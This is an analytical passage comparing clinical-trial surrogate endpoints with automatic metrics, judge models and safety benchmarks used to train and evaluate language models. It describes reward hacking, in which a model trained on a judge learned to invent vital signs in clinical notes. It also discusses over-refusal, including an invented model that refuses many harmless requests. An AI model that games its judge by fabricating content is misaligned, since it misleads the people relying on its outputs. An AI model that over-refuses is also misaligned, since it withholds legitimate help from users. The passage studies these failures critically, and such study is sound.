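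The overestimate across metrics is the more troubling result because checking one metric with a second is standard practice. Pombal and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, found the same kind of problem both when a metric selects outputs and when it filters training data. The scores of individual translations became distorted even under a related metric not used in the selection. This fits with the shared errors in Mathur and colleagues' older data. Learned metrics probably share many blind spots because they often use similar pretrained models and learn from the same collections of human ratings.

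For this reason, the organisers of WMT's 2025 translation competition treated their automatic ranking as preliminary and based the official ranking on human ratings. Chatbot developers who train on one judge model and test with another face a similar risk.

### Benchmarks and human ratings of chat models

The strongest evidence for automatic metrics comes from a study of chatbots at Meta. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) examined whether standard benchmarks, such as multiple-choice exams and reading tests, predict which models people prefer. If exam results predicted how much people liked a model's career advice, one of the study's examples, developers would have less need to score the advice itself.

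They tested four versions of Llama 2 Chat, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, on 160 benchmarks. They also paid 2,104 people to compare each model's replies with those of GPT-3.5, using more than 11,000 single requests and 2,000 longer conversations. At least three people judged each comparison on a seven-point scale.

Most benchmarks correlated strongly with human preference. The researchers also used three of the models to fit equations that predicted human ratings from benchmark scores, then tested the equations on the fourth model. The predictions were generally close.

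But this pattern did not hold for some of the behaviours that alignment training is meant to shape. Human ratings for safety, and for requests designed to provoke harmful or dishonest replies, tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into bad behaviour, or that safety evaluations may be poor measures. Ratings for open questions and for help with language had little relationship with scores on most benchmarks.

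The study's main weakness is that it has only four models, all from one family. With four data points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The models also differ mainly in size, and any two measures that improve steadily with size will correlate. A benchmark could therefore predict human ratings of career advice without measuring anything specific to advice, and the number of parameters might predict them just as well.

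Because Schaeffer and colleagues studied only four models, their table of correlations could have at most three underlying dimensions, however many distinct abilities the models have. They found that three dimensions accounted for the whole table, and interpreted these as a general ability factor along with subtler patterns such as safety. They warn that their sample limits how far the predictions apply to other models.

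The huge number of human ratings makes each model's average more precise but doesn't add models, so it doesn't solve this problem. A stronger test would include models of the same size with different training, particularly some trained heavily on the benchmarks.

### Why correlation is not enough

If a much larger study confirmed that benchmark scores predict human ratings across hundreds of chatbots, the benchmarks would be a sensible way to compare chatbots of the same kinds, but the study wouldn't show that training on them makes a chatbot better. Larger models trained on better data tend to score well on benchmarks and give replies that people like. Training a model on benchmark questions raises its score directly, without the other improvements that usually accompany a higher score.

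Medical researchers have the same difficulty with surrogate endpoints, such as blood values, which may predict patients' health without causing it. To find out whether a metric is a safe target, developers need to train on it and have people compare outputs from before and after, as both Google's team and Paulus and colleagues did. They also need to repeat the comparison as training continues, in case quality peaks and then falls.

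This test takes fairly little effort for translation, because a bilingual reader can judge a sentence quickly. But the human rating is usually a proxy for how useful the text is to people. Only one of the 34 papers in Reiter's review compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the text, and every correlation it reported was low or negative. None of the 34 measured the effect on people using a system in ordinary life.

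## Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as cholesterol or tumour size, that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, such as how long they live. Doctors have treated very large numbers of people based on such measurements, and researchers have sometimes later checked whether the patients did better. These checks are directly relevant to training on metrics, because a developer who does this also acts on a measurement in the hope that something else will improve.

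Trials use surrogates mainly because deaths take a long time and are rare over the length of a trial. Suppose 3% of patients die within a year and a new drug would reduce that to 2.25%. A trial would need to follow about 14,000 patients for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the drug also lowers blood pressure in most people who take it, a trial could show that in a few weeks with a few dozen patients. Drug development already takes 6 to 15 years, according to *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2019), so the delay matters to companies and patients. The statistician Ross Prentice wrote in 1989 that measuring the real outcome may also be "unduly invasive, uncomfortable or expensive". Several recent papers, including *Predictions as Surrogates*, repeat his reasons.

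### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate concerns premature ventricular beats, extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Hospitals began monitoring heart rhythms continuously in the late 1960s, and doctors treated extra beats because they thought these might precede lethal rhythms. The review *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes* describes two decades in which doctors gave such treatment without evidence that it helped.

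*Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) lists several studies of heart attack survivors in which people with more frequent or more severe extra heartbeats were more likely to die, regardless of how well their hearts pumped. Drugs could suppress these beats, so doctors understandably inferred that the drugs would prevent sudden deaths, but nobody had tested this in a trial large enough to detect an effect on deaths.

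The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set up the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to do so. A pilot with about 500 patients had shown that a larger study was feasible. Veeva's registry entry *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* describes a plan for 4,400 patients at 27 centres, starting in June 1987. Patients were eligible if they had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none.

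Before the main comparison, each patient tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) while a portable monitor recorded their heartbeats. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 2,309 people had entered this phase by the end of March 1989, and that the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients went on to the main comparison, where 1,455 were randomly assigned to either an active drug (encainide or flecainide) or a placebo, and the other 272 to either moricizine or a placebo.

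After an average of ten months, the results for encainide and flecainide were:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs were about two and a half times as likely to die as those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. In a later count that included a few more patients, 63 of the 755 people on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The excess included deaths from heart attacks and heart failure as well as arrhythmia.

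Every patient in the comparison had already responded to a drug, so a weak effect on the surrogate can't explain this result. Ordinary monitoring for side effects would probably have missed the problem. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor would have seen steadier heartbeats, no unusual complaints and a few more deaths. At the time, the investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

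A doctor who gave the drugs to everyone would have seen responders outlive non-responders and could easily have concluded that the drugs worked. Across CAST and its sequel, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower rate of arrhythmic death than those whose beats were hard to suppress, and most of the gap remained after adjustment for other differences between them. Many of the patients with easily suppressed beats were taking a placebo by then, so the drugs can't explain the gap, and responding to them was instead a sign of a healthier heart.

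The trial's sequel, CAST-II, tested moricizine in patients at higher risk. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that the investigators ended it early because too many patients died in the first two weeks and a long-term benefit looked unlikely. In those two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment.

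By then, encainide and flecainide were widely used. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both for life-threatening arrhythmias and for some patients with troublesome symptoms. Maloney cites manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them, and says that advertisements had played down the drugs' potential to cause dangerous rhythms.

*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes an earlier warning from a trial of a similar drug, lorcainide. By the sixth week, 9 of the 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. Among those who still had heart recordings, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic drug and noted that they had not designed the study to assess survival. The arrhythmia comparison included only half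 of the original lorcainide group and did not count deaths against the drug.

Doctors relying on the same surrogate could also have rejected a good treatment. Maloney notes that beta blockers improved survival in heart attack patients with arrhythmias, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats.

### Torcetrapib and intensive glucose lowering

People with low levels of HDL, often called "good cholesterol", have more heart attacks, even when they take statins. Torcetrapib raised HDL by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports on ILLUMINATE, a trial of the drug in 15,067 patients. All took a statin, and half also took torcetrapib.

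After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 25%. Doctors wanted both changes, but the risk of a major cardiovascular event was 25% higher than in the other group, and the risk of death was 58% higher. The investigators had planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years, but NEJM Journal Watch reports that they stopped after a median of 550 days.

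Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 points, which seemed an obvious explanation for the harm. However, the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients with larger rises had lower death rates than those with smaller rises. Barter and colleagues found signs of a side effect on hormones and salts in the blood, but couldn't rule out harm from blocking the protein itself. The cause matters for judging the surrogate because a side effect peculiar to torcetrapib would leave open the possibility that another drug could raise HDL safely, while harm from blocking the protein would count against every drug that works the same way.

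Doctors track blood sugar with glycated haemoglobin, which reflects the average level over the previous few months. People with type 2 diabetes who have higher readings also have more heart attacks and strokes. In the ACCORD trial, reported in *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, Gerstein, Miller and colleagues assigned more than 10,000 patients at high cardiovascular risk to one of two targets. The intensive group aimed for a reading below 6%, which is roughly normal, and the standard group aimed for 7% to 7.9%.

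| | Intensive target | Standard target |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 352 | 371 |
| Deaths from any cause | 257 | 203 |

The difference in the top row could easily be due to chance, but the intensive group had a 22% higher risk of death. The evidence of harm is weaker than in CAST, since the confidence interval for that increase runs from 1% to 46%. According to MDedge, neither low blood sugar shortly before death nor any particular medicine clearly explained the extra deaths.

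In one respect, ACCORD resembles training on a metric more closely than the drug trials do. Its doctors adjusted each patient's treatment to bring blood sugar down to a target, rather than testing a single drug, and the harm appeared when they lowered it further than usual. The trial gives no reason to leave blood sugar uncontrolled, because the standard group also received treatment.

### Surrogates that worked

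Many surrogates have worked well, including viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood. The virus destroys the immune cells whose loss leads to AIDS. When combinations of drugs reduced viral load to very low levels in the mid-1990s, deaths from AIDS fell sharply in countries that could afford the treatment. Regulators now accept viral load as a basis for approving HIV drugs. An earlier surrogate, the count of CD4 immune cells, was less dependable. Early treatment with zidovudine raised the count without helping people live longer.

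Blood pressure also has a strong record as a surrogate endpoint. Diuretics, beta blockers and several other kinds of drug lower it in different ways, and large trials of these drugs have found fewer strokes. A side effect of one drug is unlikely to explain a benefit that appears with all of them. Torcetrapib's effect on HDL had no comparable support from other drugs of its kind.

Good surrogates seem to lie close to the cause of the harm and respond consistently across treatments, and the same is probably true of good training metrics. A thorough set of tests checks what a program does, which is close to what the user wants from it, but a thumbs-up is far from measuring whether advice helped. People can misjudge how close a measurement is, as they did with extra heartbeats, which seemed close to sudden death because a fatal arrhythmia also disturbs the heartbeat.

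### How often cancer surrogates led to longer lives

Counting failures across a defined set of drugs shows how common they are, which famous examples can't do. Kim and Prasad made such a count for cancer drugs in a 2015 research letter, which Healio's *Few cancer drugs demonstrate OS benefit at time of FDA approval* (2015) and The ASCO Post's *Few Oncology Drugs Approved on Surrogate Endpoints Currently Have Evidence of Survival* summarise. The FDA approved 54 cancer drugs from 2008 to 2012, 36 of them based on a surrogate endpoint. The most common surrogate was the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount.

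Of the 36 drugs, 21 had traditional approval and 15 had accelerated approval, which lets patients have a promising drug while the company gathers stronger evidence. Kim and Prasad searched for later evidence on survival up to August 2015, at least two and a half years after each approval.

| Later evidence on survival | Share of the 36 drugs | Number of drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Patients lived longer | 14% | 5 |
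| No improvement | 50% | 18 |
| Unknown | 36% | 13 |

Only 5 of the 23 drugs with a known result helped patients live longer. This is a poor record, but some of the other 18 may have relieved symptoms. A survival benefit can also be hard to detect if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens. The number of drugs with unknown results is a separate problem, because a surrogate is supposed to be a temporary substitute for evidence that arrives later. Kim and Prasad noted that about 30% of the more than 400 follow-up studies the FDA had requested were still pending, ongoing or delayed years later, or had ended early.

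Surrogates can also become established without much support. Chen, Haslam and Prasad (2020), in *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval*, reviewed decisions from 1992 to 2019 and distinguished the first use of a surrogate in a given cancer from later uses. They note that cancer surrogates often have a weak or unknown correlation with survival or quality of life. The record of accelerated approvals has not changed greatly since 2015. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) cites Kim and Prasad and a 2024 follow-up by Liu and colleagues for the finding that many drugs given accelerated approval never reach full approval after trials with real clinical outcomes.

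### How researchers validate a surrogate

In his 1989 paper, Prentice proposed that a valid surrogate should give the same answer as the real outcome to the question of whether a treatment has any effect. Researchers usually turn this into four conditions:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the real outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the real outcome.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

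The fourth condition is the most demanding. If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, it requires that:

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

The condition is that once a researcher knows a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient had doesn't improve the prediction of the outcome. Any side effect that affects survival without changing the surrogate breaks this condition. Checking it requires outcome data from both treatment groups, so a trial that can check it has already measured what the surrogate was supposed to replace. Any benefit from using the surrogate would come in trials of later treatments.

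A good predictor of a disease can easily fail as a surrogate endpoint. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* discusses AI models that detect the risk of heart failure from electrocardiograms, which doctors don't traditionally use for that diagnosis. It may be unclear which feature of the recording such a model relies on. A drug might prevent heart failure without changing that feature, or change it without benefiting the heart.

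Researchers can also validate a surrogate by comparing many trials. For each trial, they estimate how much the treatment changed the surrogate and the real outcome, then check whether larger changes in the surrogate went with larger changes in the outcome. This trial-level association can be absent even when the surrogate predicts the outcome across patients. Grey hair, for example, predicts death across patients because older people have more of it, but trials of hair dyes would not show that the dyes that removed more grey prevented more deaths.

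Schultzberg (2026) proves in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that Prentice's conditions can hold without any trial-level association, and vice versa. For example, every treatment in a set of trials might affect survival only through the surrogate, but a one-point rise might add a month of life in half of the trials and remove a month in the other half. Prentice's fourth condition holds within each trial, yet a rise in the surrogate doesn't predict whether the next treatment will help. Conversely, a family of drugs might lower a harmless protein and, separately, reduce inflammation by a matching amount. The protein does nothing, so the fourth condition fails, but a larger fall in it always predicts a larger benefit.

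Trial-level association is a better guide to whether to trust a surrogate for a new treatment, because it concerns the effects of intervening. It also lets researchers calculate a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that makes a real benefit sufficiently likely.

The calculation works only if the new treatment resembles the earlier ones. *SurroPilot* (2026) points out that a surrogate's validity can also differ between groups of patients. Combining unlike trials can make a useless surrogate look good. Schultzberg constructs two groups in which changes in the surrogate don't predict changes in the outcome, but the squared correlation across both groups is 0.81 because one group has higher values of both. A single terrible translation system can make a metric look accurate in much the same way.

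### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that predicts better outcomes and still make outcomes worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 patients in each group.

| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with few extra heartbeats | 200 | 800 |
| Deaths among them | 4 (2%) | 48 (6%) |
| Patients with many extra heartbeats | 800 | 200 |
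| Deaths among them | 40 (5%) | 20 (10%) |
| All deaths | 44 (4.4%) | 68 (6.8%) |

The drug improves the surrogate, raising the number of patients with few extra beats from 200 to 800. The surrogate also predicts survival in both groups, because patients with few extra beats die less often than those with many. But the drug's toxicity adds four or five percentage points to everyone's risk of death, which outweighs the benefit of a steadier heartbeat. A researcher who knew only the placebo death rates and the drug's effect on heartbeats would have predicted 26 deaths on the drug (2% of 800 plus 5% of 200), but the actual number is 68.

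This example breaks Prentice's fourth condition, but *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) reports that a surrogate can be unsafe even if the treatment has no side effects. Chen and colleagues showed in 2007 that the paradox can occur even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate.

Suppose a treatment raises the surrogate by one point in eight out of ten patients and lowers it by one point in the other two. A point is worth one month of life for each of the eight and ten months for each of the other two.

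- The average change in the surrogate is (8 − 2) / 10, a gain of 0.6 points.
- A point is worth (8 × 1 + 2 × 10) / 10, or 2.8 months on average.
- The average change in length of life is (8 × 1 − 2 × 10) / 10, a loss of 1.2 months.

A treatment can look good on every average involving the surrogate and still shorten life because it lowers the surrogate in the patients who need it most. A training run could similarly make a chatbot's replies slightly better on most prompts but worse on the few where a bad reply is dangerous.

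*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists several later attempts to find conditions that exclude the paradox, and some of these conditions can be checked against data. A trial that measures both the surrogate and the outcome shows whether the paradox occurred in it. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) explains that it is harder to tell whether the paradox will occur in a new study that measures only the surrogate. Developers who train a model on a validated metric face the same problem.

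### Metrics as surrogates, training runs as treatments

When a developer substitutes an automatic metric for the behaviour they want, the metric corresponds to the surrogate endpoint, the behaviour to the patient's outcome, and the training run to the treatment. A study showing that judge models agree with people is like a study showing that patients with fewer extra heartbeats live longer, because neither tests an intervention.

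Several AI papers make this comparison. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) compares benchmarks for medical chatbots to surrogate outcomes and proposes testing in stages, like the phases of a clinical trial. Research on reward models has run into the same problem, though without describing it in medical terms. Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it picks the answer that people preferred, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better language models.

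Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applies trial-level association to changes in AI products. A company that runs a customer support chatbot might revise its prompt or replace its model, score the new version with a judge model, and decide whether to release it without a randomised test on users. Schultzberg argues that the company should check whether past changes that raised the judge's score also led to more solved problems. In an invented example, the judge's score explains 60% of the variation in real effects. If the company will accept at most a 10% chance that a released change does no good or makes things worse, it can use the score alone to release 14% of changes and reject 6%, but it still needs a randomised test for the other 80%.

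Errors in the judge can reverse the result. Suppose the old chatbot solves 63% of problems and the new one 65%. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because the style is less familiar, and it passes 5% of bad replies from either. It will then pass 58.55% of the old replies and 58.3% of the new ones, so a two-point gain looks like a small loss. Scoring more replies only makes the company more confident in the wrong answer. A judge that is less accurate overall but equally accurate on both versions would get the direction right.

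Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 tests of headlines from the website Upworthy. A judge model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the real outcome was how many people clicked. Changes in clarity explained about 2% of the variation in changes in clicks. The required gain in clarity was 134 points on a 100-point scale, so under the method every headline needed a randomised test. This is unsurprising, since a vague headline can attract clicks by leaving out information. The result also shows that measuring a surrogate precisely doesn't help if it is a surrogate for the wrong thing.

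This work concerns decisions about finished versions. The comparison with medicine starts to weaken when training uses the score as a reward, because that is closer to giving the treatment.

### Where the comparison weakens

Training can push a model towards outputs that the metric overrates, whereas measuring HDL in a trial doesn't change the drug's chemistry. Medicine also selects for good surrogate results to some extent, since companies choose among candidate drugs partly by their effects on surrogates, and doctors in ACCORD adjusted treatment to reach a numerical target. But training repeats this selection thousands of times.

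*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect with a simple model in which training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(β × score), then rescales the probabilities to total 1. A larger β means that training favours high scores more strongly. If 1% of a model's outputs contain an invented fact and the judge mistakenly scores them one point higher than the rest, training with β = 5 raises their share to 60%. Yet someone who checked the judge on 20 randomly chosen outputs before training would have an 82% chance of seeing no invented facts.

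Researchers found this pattern when they trained a small model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The model judging the notes rewarded completeness, including vital signs such as pulse and temperature, so the small model could score well by inventing them. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. The researchers had another model revise the judge's instructions using eight notes with reference scores, then trained the small model with the revised judge.

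| | Three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge revised using typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge revised using notes that training might favour | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The judge's completeness score rose in both trained versions, so it did not show which one had started inventing findings. There is some doubt about the exact figures because a stronger language model, not doctors, supplied the reference scores and quality ratings. But the comparison suggests a remedy. Before training begins, a developer can sample the outputs that training is likely to make common and have experts check them. This has no obvious medical equivalent, because nobody can examine in advance the people a drug will harm.

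Medicine also has the advantage of an outcome that people largely agree on. Death is easy to record, and nearly everyone wants to avoid it, although doctors and patients still have to weigh length of life against its quality. Alignment training often has no equivalent, since people disagree about what counts as good advice. The outcomes that companies measure in randomised tests, such as engagement and revenue, are often surrogates themselves. A company could show that its judge's scores predict engagement without learning whether users are better off.

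Randomised trials with long-term outcomes are rare in AI, too. A company can randomly give users the old or the new version of a chatbot, but learning whether a metric is trustworthy takes many such comparisons. In Schultzberg's simulations, a release rule designed to keep bad releases to 5% missed its target in 20% of cases when it was based on 100 past changes, and in 6% when it was based on 400. Few developers are likely to have 100 comparable training runs with results for users a year later. Once a company starts releasing changes on the score alone, it also stops collecting the evidence that would show the score had become unreliable. Schultzberg proposes continuing to run a full test on a random sample of those changes. The FDA's follow-up studies have a similar purpose, and their record suggests that companies and regulators easily neglect such checks.

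In other ways, AI developers have an easier task than doctors. They can train identical copies of one model, change only the reward and compare the results within days, whereas no two patients are identical and CAST took almost two years to produce a result. They can also discard a bad model before anyone uses it. These advantages help most with behaviours that a person can judge from the output itself, such as whether a note contains invented findings, and much less when the outcome depends on what happens to the user later.

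Research on surrogates is little help in studying omission, because it starts with an outcome that somebody has already decided to pursue. CAST couldn't show which treatments were never developed because there was no quick way to measure their effects. Finding that out would require comparing research on diseases that have an accepted surrogate with research on diseases that don't. The payments to British family doctors are a closer parallel to omission in the medical evidence, because researchers could track care that earned no reward.

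## What tests of safety and honesty measure

Medical researchers can eventually check a surrogate against deaths or heart attacks, but researchers who study the safety and honesty of language models rarely have such an outcome to count. They therefore rely mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark isn't necessarily a training reward, but it shows that someone has found an easy way to score some kind of behaviour. Even a benchmark that no model trains on can affect development, as BLEU did at Microsoft.

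### Which kinds of conduct have tests

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) is the first systematic review of public datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. It covers 144 datasets that appeared between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 44 came from an initial list put online in January 2024, 51 from suggestions received afterwards, and 49 from following references.

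| Purpose | Datasets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several aspects of safety | 53 | Responses to many kinds of harmful request |
| Social bias | 33 | Stereotypes about gender or race |
| One aspect of safety | 25 | Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear |
| Moral and social values | 23 | Knowledge of ethical norms |
| Other | 10 | Detecting harmful chat messages |

Most of the datasets (88) consist of chat-style questions or instructions, and 24 use multiple choice. Creators intended 112 of the datasets only for evaluation, while just six contain examples of good conversations made for training.

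Many of the tests took little effort to write or to score. One team combined 26 sentence patterns with about 600 descriptions of people to produce almost 460,000 test cases for bias. Of the 102 datasets published since 2023, language models wrote 21 entirely. Very few contain natural conversations between people and chatbots, and 113 of the 144 are only in English. Röttger and colleagues also noticed a growing focus on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Tests that use jailbreaks may resemble what a determined attacker would try, but they don't measure the risks to vulnerable people who mean no harm.

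*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in a more recent review of 210 benchmarks. Of these, 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, 68% used single exchanges instead of conversations, and 81% covered only risks their designers had defined in advance. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. The researchers sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as rough trends.

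Tests of agents (models that take actions with tools) also favour outcomes that a program can check. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 such tests. Of these, 28 use rule-based scoring and 34 run in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. Test designers probably use sandboxes for safety as well as cost, since a sandbox limits the harm if an agent does something dangerous.

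Developers publish results on only a few of the available tests. Röttger and colleagues looked at the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries on a popular chatbot leaderboard in July 2024. Only 16 came with any numerical safety results, and 11 of those used private tests. Across all 29 releases, developers used 14 of the public datasets. They used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, most often, at eight times.

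For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and checked which ones appeared in 11 commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026. Eight releases reported a version of MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Only three of the safety tests appeared: a bias test called BBQ in three releases, and a sycophancy test and a test of weapons-related knowledge in one. Developers also run tests outside this list, so the count doesn't show how much safety testing they did.

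### Refusal rate as a stand-in for safety

Refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. To measure it, a developer needs a list of such requests and a way to recognise a refusal, usually a judge model. HarmBench, for example, includes a classifier built from a small open model. The developer can reuse the same list for every new model and doesn't have to find out what harm an answer would have caused.

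Developers want a model that avoids causing harm and still helps with legitimate requests, so training on refusal rate alone replaces that goal with a different one. The table illustrates the problem using two invented models that each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90 | 99 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5 | 40 |

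Model B scores better on refusal rate. But if 1% of real requests are harmful and both models behave as they did in the test, then over 10,000 requests B would give nine fewer harmful answers than A and refuse 3,465 more harmless requests.

Researchers have responded with tests of over-refusal, such as XSTest and OR-Bench. These include harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A high refusal rate on these requests doesn't mean that a model refuses ordinary requests equally often, because the designers chose difficult cases. But over-refusal tests are about as easy to run as refusal tests, and a model can't do well on both by refusing everything.

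Desai and colleagues found that, across 53 models, better refusal scores tended to go with worse over-refusal scores, with an average correlation of −0.42. This suggests that some of the difference in refusal scores reflects a general readiness to refuse rather than skill at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The correlation was −0.51 among models released before October 2024 and −0.30 among later ones. Developers may have become better at avoiding the trade-off, but each group has fewer than 30 models, so the change could be due to chance.

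A poor formula can create the same problem even when the data includes harmless cases. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

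F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is 0.527, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models tested, all of which could tell the two kinds of record apart to some extent. Averaging the accuracy on safe records and the accuracy on unsafe records would take no extra work and would give this model a score of only 0.5.

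Refusal rate also doesn't account for how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common those requests are among the real conversations in WildChat. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate. Such requests make up about 0.05% and 0.14% of real ones, so in every million real requests, the model would answer roughly 11 about self-harm and 69 involving hate. The refusal rates are less than three percentage points apart, but failures involving hate would be about six times as common. This estimate still gives every failure equal weight, regardless of how serious it is.

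A determined attacker can also try more than once. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) give the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Ulurmak and Kurban looked for public evidence on ten recent models and found single-attempt results for seven but 100-attempt results for only two. They filled gaps with estimates, so their scores are a poor basis for ranking the models, but the missing results show how often developers report only the easier, single-attempt measurement.

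OpenAI changed how it trains refusals when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It had trained earlier models to comply or refuse based on the request. The new method, called "safe completions", rewards answers for being helpful as long as they are safe. Someone who asks about a dangerous chemical reaction might get general safety information without a recipe. OpenAI reported that the new method made models more helpful, safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and less severe in their remaining failures. This reward is closer to what developers want than refusal rate is, but a model still grades each answer for safety and helpfulness, so the result depends on how accurate those grades are.

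### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A test described as a safety test can mostly measure how capable a model is. To find such tests, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language, and calculated the weighted combination that best captured the differences between the models. This "capabilities score" accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked whether models that ranked higher on the capabilities score also ranked higher on each safety test.

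The table shows some of the results, with every test scored so that higher means safer. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

| Test | What it scores | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
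| MT-Bench | Replies that a judge model rates highly | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

In the study, scores on about half of the safety tests correlated closely with ability. These tests are still useful, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in that respect. But a developer could raise the score just by training a larger model, then mistake the gain for progress on safety or advertise it as such. A developer who trained a model mainly on maths and code might also see its TruthfulQA score improve and conclude that honesty needs no training of its own. The more capable models in this group were more sycophantic, which is a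 reason to doubt that conclusion.

Two scores for the same quality can behave very differently. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On MMLU, one measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while the Brier score, another common measure, had a correlation of 0.96. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always gives 99% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always gives 60%. Their Brier scores are about 0.10 and 0.24, where lower is better. The overconfident model gets the better score because it is right more often, although only the second model is well calibrated.

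These correlations come from older models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral. The closest repeat on newer models is the study by Desai and colleagues, which used a different method and found a weaker version of the same pattern. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more with ability tests than with tests of other safety qualities, by an average of 0.04 (0.06 among models released since October 2024). Tests meant to measure the same safety quality often ranked models differently, which was much less common for ability tests.

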